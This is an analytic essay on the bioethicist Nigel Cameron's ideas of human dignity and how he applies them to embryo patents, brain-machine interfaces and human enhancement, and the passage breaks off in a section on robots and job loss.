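# Nigel Cameron on human dignity, artificial intelligence, robots and human enhancement

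## Human dignity in Cameron's bioethics

Nigel M. de S. Cameron is a British-born bioethicist who writes on what technology should and should not do to human beings. His central idea is human dignity, by which he means the worth that every human being has by being human, regardless of ability. He bases it on the belief, from the book of Genesis, that God made human beings in his own image. Cameron first applied the idea to abortion, euthanasia and research on embryos, and later to genetic engineering, brain implants, robots and artificial intelligence. None of his works sets it out as a system, so his framework has to be pieced together from an edited book, magazine columns, an encyclopedia entry, testimony to Congress and two short papers of 2010, which are not always consistent with one another.

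Cameron studied at Cambridge and Edinburgh, founded the journal *Ethics and Medicine* in 1983 and published *The New Medicine: Life and Death after Hippocrates* in 1991. He taught theology at Trinity Evangelical Divinity School in the 1990s and later became a research professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, according to the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Nigel M. de S. Cameron, PhD, MBA* (2017). He has served on US delegations to the UN General Assembly and UNESCO and has testified before both houses of Congress. In 2007 he founded the Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies in Washington and led it for ten years, according to Whova's conference biography, *Nigel Cameron*. He wrote two books on robots near the end of that period.

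### The 2004 book

Cameron and Charles Colson, the founder of the Christian ministry Prison Fellowship, edited the book that brought these subjects together, *Human Dignity in the Biotech Century* (Colson and Cameron, 2004). They collected twelve essays to argue that the century's great debates on ethics and public policy would be about biotechnology, and to prepare Christians to take part in them.

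Colson's introduction, "Can We Prevent the 'Abolition of Man'?", takes up a challenge from C. S. Lewis, and Cameron follows with "Christian Vision for the Biotech Century: Toward a Strategy". Four essays deal with the science and its uses: David Prentice's "The Biotech Revolution", C. Ben Mitchell's "The New Genetics and the Dignity of Humankind", Christopher Hook's "Techno Sapiens" and David Stevens's "Promise and Peril". William Saunders writes on "The Human Embryo Debate", and Paige Comstock Cunningham's "Learning from Our Mistakes" discusses the anti-abortion movement and the new bioethics. The rest concern law and politics: Nathan Adams's "An Unnatural Assault on Natural Law", Wesley J. Smith's "Lessons from the Cloning Debate", Henk Jochemsen's "Biotech and Public Policy" (on Europe) and Richard Doerflinger's "Confronting Technology at the Beginning of Life". An appendix contains a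 manifesto on biotechnology and human dignity, whose signatories welcomed research "firmly tethered to moral truth". A reviewer for the Center for Bioethics and Culture, a group Cameron had chaired, quoted that line to counter the charge that such people oppose technology itself.

Cameron's own chapter is more about strategy than doctrine. It divides bioethics into three phases and calls for two changes in how Christians campaign. A survey of the field from the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity summarizes these changes as giving the newer questions the same weight as abortion and making "uneasy alliances" with people who distrust the technology but do not share Christians' view of abortion. Muehlenberg, a sympathetic reviewer, notes that Cameron's latest phase already covered robotics and nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

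Hook's chapter goes furthest in that direction. Its subtitle lists nanotechnology, cybernetics (here, joining bodies to machines) and transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. So the 2004 book did cover machines, but mainly as a means of altering people. None of the twelve titles mentions artificial intelligence or robots.

The reviewer for Publishers Weekly (2004) found the collection worthwhile but uneven. The contributors were more often lobbyists and heads of organisations than academics, and they were not subtle. Colson, for example, called the therapeutic use of embryonic stem cells "high-tech cannibalism". The reviewer praised Prentice, Hook and especially Cunningham, who saw that opponents of abortion might find allies among Greens and supporters of abortion rights. The most serious complaint was that the book lacked a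 theological framework coherent enough to be the "Christian vision" promised in its subtitle. Cameron supplied some of that framework six years later.

### Taking, making and faking life

The three phases have become Cameron's best-known idea. In a 2006 column for Christianity Today, he sorted the problems of bioethics into taking life, making life and faking life. The first covered abortion and euthanasia, and the second covered cloning, designer babies and inheritable genetic changes. The third included artificial intelligence, by which he meant brain implants "and then humanoid robots?"

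The last heading, faking life, adds machines to a field that had developed around hospitals and fertility clinics. Cameron thought it might be the biggest of the three. His example was a device that lets a brain-damaged person lead a full life, and that a healthy and wealthy person might then use to become superhuman. A writer for the ERLC, the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm, quotes Cameron's more general description of faking life as "dis-integrating" the biological human being and melding it with other species or with machines.

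The boundaries between the categories vary from text to text. In his encyclopedia entry *Christianity, Bioethics in*, Cameron used only two stages and put cybernetics with cloning in the later one. The ERLC writer files genetic engineering under faking life, whereas Cameron's column put it under making. More important, "faking" covers both altering human beings, as a brain implant does, and imitating them, as a humanoid robot does. Because the robot does not alter a human being, any offence against dignity must lie in what it does to the people who live with it. Cameron's scheme sorts subjects but does not by itself explain what is wrong with any of them.

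Cameron came closest to an explanation in the encyclopedia entry when he wrote that Christians may ask whether it is worse to take a life made in God's image or to make a life in an image of our own devising. He left the question open, but asking it implies that designing human beings is comparable in seriousness to killing them, which needs an argument.

### The argument of 2010

Cameron made the argument in two short papers that share many sentences. Cameron and Wyatt wrote *Ethics, Emerging Technologies and the Human Future* (2010) for a congress of the Lausanne Movement, an international evangelical network. Cameron and James wrote *In Search of “Better Humans” and a Brave New World* for the British series *Ethics in Brief* in autumn 2010.

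Cameron and Wyatt start from an old distinction between natural beings and artifacts, the things people make. For most of history human beings could reshape everything around them except their own nature. Genetics, neuroscience and nanotechnology are making it possible to reshape that too.

Both papers then discuss Lewis's 1943 essay *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis held that what people call humanity's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". With inheritable genetic change, for example, those who choose a child's genes gain power over the child, who had no say. In *Bioethics in Narnia?* (Christianity Today, 2005), Cameron suggested that the essay's closing pages might be the most significant by any writer of the twentieth century.

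Cameron and his co-authors also conclude from Lewis that when a species decides what its members will be, it turns them, and itself, into "artifacts of our own manufacture".

Cameron and Wyatt base human dignity on what human beings are "by creation", not on function or biological potential. A person with a severe disability, or with a gene that others would rather screen out, therefore has full dignity. They add that God took a human body in Jesus and raised that body from the dead, which they read as God endorsing the original design. They conclude that people are not free to change the body "without very careful thought", which is a weaker conclusion than their argument suggests.

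Cameron never quite connects Lewis's argument about power with the Genesis account of human worth, but the connection is easy to see. People design an artifact to a specification and judge it by how well it performs. If a human being's worth does not depend on performance, making one to a specification applies the wrong kind of standard. Lewis identifies who gains power over whom, and dignity explains why the people who were designed have a complaint even when the design turns out well.

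How much of this needs Christian belief?

| Premise | Does it need Christian belief? |
|---|---|
| Every human being has equal worth, whatever he or she can do | No. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights affirms equal dignity and gives no religious ground |
| That worth comes from the image of God | It needs belief in the God of Genesis, so Jews can share it |
| God took and raised a human body, so people should be slow to redesign it | Yes |
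| Power over human nature is the power of some people over others | No |
| People who design their own kind turn them into artifacts | No, though it assumes that the line between the natural and the made has moral weight |
| Nobody may own a human being | No |

Lewis himself kept theology out of the argument. According to The American Mind's *C. S. Lewis A Political Primer*, he used the essay to defend a moral law that people can know through reason and experience, without revelation. Humanitas' *The Abolition of Man* adds that he called this law the Tao, a Chinese term, because he was writing for a broad audience. Cameron likewise urged Christians, in the encyclopedia entry, to work out what they believe about human nature and then "with equal vigor" to put it into public terms. In the 2006 column, he credited the Enlightenment with having done this for human rights.

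Defending human dignity in secular terms makes it harder to answer the philosopher Peter Singer, who holds that favouring human beings merely because they belong to our species is as irrational as racism. A believer can reply that the species matters because God made it in his image. Someone who has dropped that premise needs another answer, and Cameron conceded in the encyclopedia entry that Christians had offered little response to Singer.

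### A worked example: patents on engineered embryos

Both 2010 papers use the same case to illustrate commodification, the treatment of human beings, their bodies or their embryos as things to own, patent or sell. In July 2003 the US House of Representatives passed an amendment by Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, that barred the Patent and Trademark Office from spending money on patents for "claims directed to or encompassing a human organism". Baptist Press reported that Weldon's reason was that human beings, including embryos, should never be anyone's property. The biotechnology industry's trade group, BIO, opposed the measure and, according to Cameron and his co-authors, argued that genetically engineered human embryos should be patentable.

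That is roughly right about BIO's legal position but incomplete about its reasons. BIO's *New Patent Legislation Sets Dangerous Precedent And Stifles Research* (2003) complained that nobody had defined "human organism", so the ban might cover stem cells, replacement tissue and gene therapy. It also called the ban unnecessary, because the Patent Office had refused claims on human beings since 1987, citing the constitutional ban on slavery. But BIO also objected that the amendment would block patents on a human organism "at any stage of development", and its chart of inventions did not shade a genetically modified embryo as unpatentable. National Right to Life News, published by a group that campaigned for the amendment, cites a BIO memo to the same effect. BIO's Michael Werner denied the charge in The Washington Times (2003), saying that BIO's companies had no interest in patents on embryos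 or human beings.

On Cameron's premises, the embryo belongs to the human species, so it has the worth of a human being and nobody may own it. Engineering the embryo doesn't change this, because its worth never depended on its traits. Under patent law as BIO explained it, however, engineering does matter. A human being conceived in the ordinary way is a "product of nature" and nobody can patent it, but a living organism with physical characteristics that result from human intervention may qualify. In the 2010 papers, the idea that intervention turns a natural being into an artifact sounds like metaphor, but BIO's lawyers used it as a working rule, under which the same intervention could open the being to a patent claim.

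The case also has limits that Cameron does not mention. A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention, but it does not make the holder the owner of a particular embryo. The amendment also left laboratories free to create, alter and destroy embryos as before. It changed little in practice. The Patent Office explained in a letter in the Congressional Record that its examiners already rejected any claim to a human life-form at any stage of development. Congress enacted the ban in 2004 as a condition on spending. The Congressional Record (2011) shows that the House considered it again in June 2011, alongside a European rule against patents on commercial uses of embryos, and that year's patent reform made it permanent.

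Everyone in the dispute agreed that nobody may own a person, but they disagreed about embryos. Here Cameron's framework depends on a premise that many people reject, that belonging to the human species is enough to give an embryo worth. In *Preparing for the Biotech Century*, a radio talk of January 2002, Cameron recalled telling a Senate hearing that human dignity is indivisible, so one cannot respect one human being and deny that respect to another. By Cameron's account, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who sat beside him, answered that the early embryo is not a member of our species. That is hard to defend as biology. A better reply would grant that the embryo is human but deny that this alone gives it worth.

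Cameron (2001), in *Testimony of Nigel Cameron, Ph.D*, told the Senate that people can oppose destroying the early embryo without believing it is a full human person. He offered three possible grounds: we do not know whether the embryo has full dignity and so should be prudent; its potential to become a person demands respect; or its membership of our species sets it apart from other laboratory material. None of these requires Christian belief. The appeal to potential, however, is hard to reconcile with his later claim, in 2010, that dignity does not reside in "our biological potential". Prudence involves weighing risks against benefits, but in the 2001 testimony Cameron also defended a principle of restraint that forbids such weighing: there are things we shall never do, whatever benefit they bring.

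### What Cameron asks of policy, and of allies

Cameron and Wyatt end with three general demands. Ethical principles should set the ground rules for the new powers, with specific laws for technologies such as cognitive enhancement and animal-human hybrids. Patent law should keep human nature from becoming property. Governments should outlaw genetic discrimination "comprehensively".

The demand about discrimination follows most directly from dignity, because if worth does not vary with ability, it cannot vary with genes either. In a Christmas letter for the Center for Bioethics and Culture (2003), Cameron predicted that the biggest issue of the century would be the revival of eugenics, which he defined as the idea that good genes make a person more valuable and bad genes less. A 2008 federal law in the United States goes part of the way towards meeting the demand. It protects people from genetic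 discrimination by employers and health insurers, but does not cover life or disability insurance. Such laws still leave parents and clinics free to choose among embryos. Cameron and Wyatt pointed to Germany, where doctors could offer in vitro fertilisation but had to implant embryos "without quality control", though they did not include such a rule among their own demands. The German parliament relaxed the rule in 2011 for serious hereditary disease.

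Cameron thought that to succeed, Christians would have to stop treating abortion as the model for every other issue. He and Wyatt warned that religious conservatives who do so "unwittingly marginalise their position" and help the people in science and business who want no limits. Such conservatives drive off allies who share their concern about a particular technology but not their view of abortion. In Christianity Today's *Biopolitics* (2006), Cameron observed that progressives were divided and that many sided with conservatives on cloning, inheritable genetic changes and the patenting of genes. A listener to a lecture that Bouma recorded remembered Cameron's advice as a slogan: whoever was pro-life in the twentieth century must become "pro-human" in the twenty-first. Cameron uses "pro-human" to mean policy that welcomes technology which serves human beings and limits technology which would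 remake or replace them.

The advice is politically sound, but Cameron did not always follow it. An ally who supports abortion rights can accept Lewis's argument about power and the equal worth of everyone already born, but will probably not accept that an embryo a few days old has the dignity of an adult, which the patent example assumes. Some of these allies would still oppose embryo patents, but because they distrust the industry rather than for Cameron's reason.

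### Is dignity a useful concept?

In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept". She argued that it means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy, and that ethicists could drop the word and lose nothing. The psychologist Steven Pinker added in 2008 that people mostly use it to condemn whatever gives them the creeps. In *Dignity*, a chapter on the ethics of AI, Stahl (2023) reports both criticisms and applies a test that goes back to Macklin, which is to remove the word from an argument and see whether anything is missing.

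Much of Cameron's case survives this test, which is awkward for him. Genetic discrimination is still unfair, Lewis's point about power is still a point about domination, and the ban on owning persons still rests on the abolition of slavery. The argument fails without dignity only where someone is human but arguably not a person, and Cameron could reply that this is why he needs the word. Respect for persons, if it means respect for their autonomy, protects those who can make choices, while dignity in his sense also covers the newborn, the patient with advanced dementia and the embryo. So Macklin is wrong that the concept has no content of its own. But that content is the claim that opponents dispute, and repeating the word does not support it. To defend it, Cameron has to rely on the image of God or on the more modest grounds he gave the Senate.

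Stahl's conclusion is less hostile. Dignity may override other values in extreme cases, but in debates about AI it should count as "an equal among equals", beside safety, privacy, autonomy and the benefits of the technology. Courts have sometimes given it more weight. In 2004 a German court held that police had violated a kidnapper's dignity when they threatened him to find out where an eleven-year-old was, though they believed the child might still be alive. Whether or not that ruling was right, giving dignity that much weight would end most discussions of care robots before anyone had looked at what the robots do for old people.

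Cameron's principle of restraint has this force. He could point out that Stahl's list of extreme cases includes "reproductive manipulation" alongside slavery and torture, so much of what Cameron calls making life might keep its special protection. Faking life is harder for him, because he would have to show that some use of a machine belongs on the same list, or else accept dignity as one consideration among others.

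Some philosophers offer a different kind of support by defending dignity without theology. Hanna and Kazim (2021), in *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, build on Immanuel Kant's distinction between things with a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, and things with dignity, which cannot. They ask the sceptic whether he could rationally consent to being beheaded merely because of his skin colour or beliefs. Anyone who says no, they argue, already claims a worth that forbids others to treat him or her as a mere thing. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a sceptic can refuse on the grounds that he wants to live, or that the killing would be unjust, without appealing to dignity.

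Hanna and Kazim's positive account is more useful to Cameron. They hold that dignity is an endowment rather than an achievement, that nobody loses it by behaving badly, and that persons are not commodities. This covers most of what Cameron wants to say about ownership without relying on Genesis. But Hanna and Kazim ground dignity in innate capacities for thought, feeling and free action. They argue that a human embryo younger than about fourteen days is not yet an individual human animal, that a fetus is not a person before consciousness begins at 25 to 32 weeks, and that an infant born without most of its brain never becomes a person.

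Cameron would have to disagree with them on this point, since he says dignity does not depend on capacities. The choice between the two accounts matters more for some of his subjects than for others. It matters for the engineered embryo in the patent dispute, which has no dignity to violate on the Kantian account. It matters less for an adult who has a brain implant or has lost a job to a machine, because the Kantian account gives that person as much dignity as Cameron does.

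## Human enhancement and brain-machine interfaces

Enhancement gives people functions that humans lack, or raises functions above the human level. Therapy restores a function that illness or injury has damaged. A brain-machine interface, which passes signals between a brain and a computer, could do either. In 2006 Cameron used such interfaces as an example to explain what he meant by faking life. Two years later he centred his testimony on them before a congressional subcommittee that normally dealt with terrorism and nuclear weapons.

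### The hearing of 19 June 2008

*Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008), the record of a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing, opens with Brad Sherman's comparison of human modification to nuclear weapons. Sherman, a California Democrat who chaired the Subcommittee on Terrorism, Nonproliferation and Trade, wanted to know whether human modification would need something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about the bomb in 1939, the bomb followed six years later, and the treaty took more than two decades after that. Sherman expected human modification to arrive gradually, with its medical benefits first, so governments would have to agree on limits without a frightening event to push them.

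Jamie Metzl of the Asia Society outlined a treaty on genetic enhancement. Countries that led in genetics would share basic science with countries that accepted common rules, experts would keep the list of abuses up to date, and violators would lose access to some of the benefits. Without a treaty, he argued, a country that disapproved of enhancement could only fall behind, join in or try to coerce the others.

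Metzl himself saw the main weakness of the comparison, which is that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, while no clear step separates screening out a disease from choosing a trait. Sherman added that the nuclear treaty lets a country come within months of a bomb, which he compared to letting the public within eight inches of the gold at Fort Knox and trusting the law to stop them taking it. Metzl still wanted to restrict applications and leave the science alone, because knowledge "will find a way". This is a serious problem with brain implants, since research that helps paralysed patients could also help soldiers. Paul Billings, a physician and geneticist, doubted that most of these projects would work at all and thought a new gun was a bigger threat to American lives.

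Cameron shared the fear of a race to re-engineer the brain but did not endorse the treaty. In his written statement, *Prepared Witness Testimony*, he warned that such a race could destabilise relations between states and produce a "super-race", ending the Renaissance and Enlightenment ideals on which democracy depends. He complained that nobody had settled which international body should deal with it.

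### An American report and a European reply

Cameron's main evidence that serious people wanted such a future was *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), which Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited for the US National Science Foundation. It covered the combined development of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). The contributors hoped for better senses and memory, brain-to-brain communication, and direct links between brains and machines. One passage imagined humanity becoming like a single "interconnected 'brain'" by the end of the century. Another proposed a new sense that would let a reader "take a book and gulp it down".

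Cameron thought transhumanism had plainly influenced the report, but he was more troubled that senior figures at the foundation took such ideas seriously and welcomed them. That was a fair reason for Congress to pay attention, although the volume grew out of a workshop and was more a collection of hopes than a government programme.

Cameron preferred the response from Europe. *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann, 2004) presented the conclusions of a 25-member expert group appointed by the European Commission. The group rejected "engineering of the mind and of the body" as a research goal and proposed engineering *for* the mind and the body instead. Researchers might, for example, improve the surroundings in which people make decisions, or help them monitor their own health. The group admitted that people might still surrender freedom and responsibility to machines that act for them.

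Cameron told the subcommittee that cognitive science was the group's major area of concern. This is incomplete, since the group also recommended that European governments "expand and deepen their commitment" to the field. It wanted more research on converging technologies, with publicly chosen goals and a strict separation from military ambitions.

The European distinction also differs from the one between therapy and enhancement, though Cameron drew on both. One of the group's examples was an artificial sensor joined to nerve cells to restore sight, which is therapy even though it alters the body. Glasses that recognised every face in a crowd would give their wearer an ability above the human level without altering the body.

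### What Cameron told the subcommittee

In his spoken testimony, Cameron said that the brain-machine interface might prove "the single most significant question to be discussed in the 21st century" because it would merge questions about biology with questions about machines. He asked politicians to give the subject more weight and said that, for that purpose, he was taking no view on the merits of any particular use.

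Cameron went further in his written statement, arguing that these devices would invariably be "dual use", entering medicine as legitimate treatments that could then also enhance healthy people. He quoted an editorial in the journal *Neurology* that described cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the hearing nerve, as the leading example of a machine providing input to the human nervous system. Stimulators for epilepsy and movement disorders were also already in use. If he is right, banning such devices when they first enter medicine would keep treatment from patients, while waiting would leave regulators to deal with a product that many people already have.

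Cameron also cited Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, whose essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Cameron read the essay as offering two scenarios of doom, in which either an unintended disaster or deliberate enhancement ends human nature as we know it. But Joy feared most that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, so that a small group or a single accident could cause enormous harm. Joy wanted to give up some lines of research altogether, but Cameron drew on his warning without adopting that remedy.

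The statement promises six sets of policy questions and lists five:

- how much physical risk is acceptable
- what happens to privacy and medical confidentiality
- whether poor countries will share the benefits
- what military uses raise
- what the technology does to "the human condition"

A government could ask the first four questions about almost any powerful technology. Cameron thought no question was more important than the fifth, but he admitted it was hard to define and did not define it.

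Cameron said he raised these issues so early because it was prudent to assume that leading researchers' expectations might come true. That is a good reason to hold a hearing, but such expectations are a poor guide to what to regulate first. One forecast he mentioned, that all cancer would be curable or manageable by 2015, was wrong.

### Human rights instead of theology

Cameron did not appeal to God or to Genesis in his testimony. The word "dignity" appears once in his written statement, where he described UNESCO's 2005 Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights. He offered the declaration as a precedent because it places new technologies within a framework of rights that governments already accept.

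He explained the approach when Donald Manzullo, an Illinois Republican, asked whether there was "a fixed immutable standard by which to judge truth". Richard Hayes, director of the Center for Genetics and Society, answered no. Cameron replied that human rights are the international community's working version of a large part of the truth, which people can accept for very different reasons. A Christian who believes in human rights because of the image of God can sign the same declaration as a secular lawyer who believes in them because of what happened in the Second World War.

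People who agree on rights may still disagree about enhancement, which weakens this approach. The 2005 declaration has no article on the subject. Transhumanists also appeal to human rights when they argue that adults should be free to alter their own bodies. To use the declaration to justify a limit on brain implants, Cameron would have to show whose rights an implant violates.

Two other exchanges concerned embryos. Edward Royce, a California Republican, asked whether science should eliminate sickle cell anaemia if it could. Cameron called embryo screening a "minefield" for anyone seeking consensus, because some people who do not share the pro-life view of the embryo still regard screening as eugenics. He predicted political pressure to make inheritable genetic changes instead, since these could prevent disease without discarding embryos. This prediction is uncomfortable for his own side,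 because a campaign to protect embryos could increase support for designing descendants, which Lewis had warned against.

David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, was troubled by the creation of embryos for research. Cameron answered that he was conservative on the embryo himself, but that it was "a shame" people had been so preoccupied with it, because it had distracted them from questions that would affect everyone. Hayes, who described himself as pro-choice, then said that he too opposed creating embryos for experiments. Cameron had been urging Christians to form alliances of this kind, though this one concerned embryos rather than those wider questions.

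### Where does therapy end?

Cameron conceded that the line between therapy and enhancement "is not easily drawn" but thought there was a clear difference in principle between restoring a function and going beyond the human level, especially in intelligence.

Sherman drew a much stricter line than Cameron, though he called it very permissive. According to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, his "absolute red line" included anything that raised a person above the average human being. He would let doctors repair a heart due to fail at 40, but not improve one that would last to 100.

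| Case | Does it restore function? | Does it exceed the human level (Cameron)? | Does it exceed the average (Sherman)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant for an adult who has gone deaf | Yes | No | No |
| Measles vaccine for a healthy child | No, it prevents a loss | No, people who survive measles are immune too | No, most people are immune |
| Drug that gives an average student an excellent memory | No | No | Yes |
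| Implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor by thought | Yes, it restores communication | Yes in its means, since nobody can do this unaided | No in its result |
| Implant that gives a healthy person a memory no human has had | No | Yes | Yes |

Vaccines are a common objection to the distinction, because they improve healthy people and almost nobody minds. They do not refute Cameron's version, but they show that his two categories leave a gap, since a vaccine neither restores a function nor exceeds the human level. The memory drug, which is much more controversial, falls into the same gap, so Cameron's principle neither permits nor forbids it.

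The cochlear implant is clearly therapy when it restores ordinary hearing, but it would become enhancement if engineers extended it to pick up ultrasound. Regulators would therefore have to distinguish therapy from enhancement by how a device is used, and uses are harder to police than devices. The cursor implant is harder to classify because it restores an ordinary ability by unusual means. Cameron could solve this by judging only the result, and he probably should, since otherwise his principle would count against the patients he wanted to help.

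In *Dignity and Enhancement* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines enhancement as improving some part of an organism beyond its "reference state", or adding a function that it lacked. But the reference state could be what is normal for that person, for that person in the prime of life, or for the species. Treating an 80-year-old's memory until it matches a 30-year-old's is enhancement if the standard is what is normal at 80, and therapy by the other standards, so a law that distinguishes the two would have to choose a standard.

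### The "new feudalism"

Cameron and Wyatt (2010) predicted that if the line failed, wealthy people would buy brain chips for memory, skills or communication, and their intelligence and wealth would compound. The result might be "a new feudalism" in which the enhanced held every kind of power. Cameron and James made the same prediction.

For this to happen, the chips would have to make a large difference and stay expensive long enough for the first buyers to entrench themselves. Mobile phones began as luxuries and reached most of the world within a few decades, but the best private schools are still expensive. An implant that needs brain surgery for each customer looks more like private schooling, at least until surgery becomes cheap.

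Equal access to implants would stop the rich from buying intelligence that then earns them more wealth, but it would not remove the pressure to take part. If nearly everyone had a better memory, people who refused an implant would fall behind, and those who accepted one would gain little over one another. Cameron and James report a similar fear among British medical experts, that "smart drugs" could fuel an over-competitive society. Equal access would also leave power with whoever made, updated and could switch off the implants. Even if a state ended the inequality Cameron described by giving everyone the same free device, its citizens could still depend on the state as vassals depended on a lord.

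Metzl had put a sharper version of the worry to the subcommittee. He asked whether, if the rich had brains that really worked better, it would begin to make sense for them to run institutions and make decisions for everyone else. If human dignity means that people's worth does not depend on their abilities, greater intelligence gives nobody a right to rule. The principle cannot stop voters from choosing enhanced candidates, or companies from hiring them, but it rules out treating other people's interests as less important.

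George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi make the more violent prediction that a new species would enslave or kill the old one, or be killed first. Bostrom (2005) replies in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that laws and institutions already hold together societies of people with very different abilities. He gives the example that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth but do not. He also expects a continuum of people with different modifications rather than two separate camps.

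This argument is persuasive about massacre but less so about feudalism. Tall people do not use their height to become taller, whereas Cameron's enhanced class uses its intelligence to gain more intelligence and money, and would not need violence. Bostrom accepts that inequity and discrimination could become serious and says they would then call for social remedies. He may be right, but those who had gained most would be best placed to block such remedies.

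### Can enhancement reduce dignity?

If human dignity is intrinsic, as Cameron and Wyatt hold, an implant cannot take it away. The claim that enhancement threatens human dignity must then mean something else, and Bostrom's two papers help clarify what that is.

In the 2005 paper, Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "dignity". One is a moral status, an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. The other is a quality, a kind of worthiness or nobility that people have to different degrees. He argues that posthumans, his word for people or their descendants with abilities far beyond ours, could have dignity in both senses.

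The political theorist Francis Fukuyama feared that abandoning the idea of a unique human worth would endanger equality for everyone. Bostrom replies that a society can extend respect to more beings without reducing it for others. Western societies extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to people who were not white, and nobody else had to lose it. He argues that they could extend it to posthumans too.

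On dignity as a quality, Bostrom responds to Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council and predicted that technical mastery of human nature would leave mankind like "a contented cow". Kass pointed to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, but Bostrom objects that Huxley's characters are not enhanced, and that their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them. He recommends defending individual choice against such rulers. He accepts that some people would choose badly, but notes that some already lead unworthy lives, and he prefers education and persuasion to a ban.

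Bostrom also accuses critics of a double standard. They object that a genetically enhanced child might later feel "programmed", but nobody would ban playing Mozart to pregnant women on that ground, even if it made children more musical. Critics also complain that parents would gain power over their descendants. Bostrom replies that those descendants will have better technology and could reverse changes they disliked. The charge of a double standard is strong, but the reply about reversal is weaker, because nobody can undo a childhood and some changes to a developing brain may be permanent.

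The 2008 paper, which Kass's former council commissioned, concentrates on dignity as a quality. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's description of dignified people as composed, self-contained and hard to corrupt. On this account, enhancing self-control and concentration would usually make people more dignified, but greatly enhancing empathy might destroy their composure unless a firm sense of purpose went with it. In the extreme case, a person would resemble a rat that has electrodes in the reward areas of its brain and presses a lever for stimulation until it collapses. That person would have lost nearly all dignity in this sense.

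How a person acquires a trait also matters. Bostrom compares people who are calm by temperament, through long effort, and because of an antidepressant. He thinks the effort deserves extra credit, but argues that a trait someone deliberately chose, even one produced by a drug, may belong to that person more authentically than one that came by luck. In his view, it is undignified to take a drug because of an advertisement or to refuse one out of prejudice or laziness. He concludes that nobody can settle in advance whether enhancement in general would raise or lower dignity as a quality.

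None of this directly refutes Cameron, because he treats dignity as a status. But it does mean he cannot show that enhancement destroys human dignity by describing shallow or drugged people, since on his own view they would have as much dignity as anyone else.

Two arguments remain. The first is that enhancement could lead people to stop respecting a dignity that everyone still has, which is the strongest part of the feudalism prediction. The second concerns people whose status is in doubt. Cameron and Wyatt quote the theologian Oliver O'Donovan on the crime of "making babies to be ambiguously human". If worth comes from belonging to the human species, a sufficiently altered descendant might lack it, or might live among people who thought so. Bostrom would grant such a person full status. This is the better answer for the person concerned, but Cameron could accept it only by making worth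 depend less on species.

Neither argument gives a healthy adult much reason to refuse a single safe implant. To give a stronger reason, Cameron would have to return to the Christian claim, which he left out of his testimony, that God endorsed the body's original design.

### Brain implants now

People who have brain implants today are patients. Surgeons had fitted more than a million cochlear implants by 2022, and deep brain stimulators reduce tremor in Parkinson's disease. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that implanted electrodes had turned a paralysed man's attempts to speak into words with up to 97 per cent accuracy. Elon Musk's company Neuralink said in September 2025 that twelve people with severe paralysis had received its implant, which lets them control a computer by thought.

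Cameron was right that the technology would arrive as therapy. It has not spread to healthy people, and the devices restore only part of what their users have lost. But Neuralink explicitly aims to go further, saying its mission is to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs today and "unlock human potential tomorrow". Governments are also competing. In 2025 China adopted a plan to build an internationally competitive brain-interface industry by 2030, though a race for medical products and markets is not yet the race to re-engineer minds that Cameron feared.

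UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Like the 2005 declaration, it is based on human rights and human dignity and is not legally binding. It advises against using neurotechnology on children and young people for non-therapeutic purposes, because their brains are still developing. It also warns against monitoring employees' brains to measure their productivity. International guidance therefore distinguishes therapy from enhancement, but mainly to protect people too young to decide for themselves.

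Binding law has mostly addressed privacy, the second of Cameron's five questions. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024. An American company selling an implant to healthy adults would have to persuade the Food and Drug Administration that the implant was safe and effective for its intended use, but the agency does not consider whether that use would take people beyond the human level.

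## Robots and the loss of work

In *Will robots take your job?*, Cameron (2017) expects robots to severely disrupt labour markets even if full employment, meaning that most people who look for a job can find one, eventually returns. He also sees a "non-trivial possibility" that it will not return. His first prediction would be correct even if the disruption lasted only one generation, whereas the second possibility is a lasting shortage of jobs. He repeated both claims in *Are the Robots coming for our jobs?* (2021), a chapter in a collection of Christian essays.

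Cameron points to the taxi drivers who lost trade to Uber and the shops that lost customers to Amazon as early signs of disruption. Neither company did this mainly with robots, and both created many low-paid jobs, but he expects self-driving cars and automated warehouses to eliminate almost all of those jobs too.

### How machines could end full employment

Cameron starts with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1930 of "technological unemployment", his term for the joblessness that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it.

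Suppose a country has 30 million jobs and machines eliminate 3 per cent of them each year. If new work appears at the same rate, the country keeps full employment, but the disruption forces 900,000 people a year to find a different job. If new work appears at only 2 per cent a year, employment shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and after 20 years the country has about 18 per cent fewer jobs.

Cameron is only half right to list Keynes among the economists who foresaw the end of full employment, because Keynes thought the problem was temporary. He expected a 15-hour working week by 2030. Haldane (2015), then chief economist of the Bank of England, reminded British trade unionists of this prediction in *Labour's share*. A society that needs less labour can shorten everyone's week instead of leaving some people without work. Britain's working week has already fallen from about 50 hours a century ago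 to about 30.

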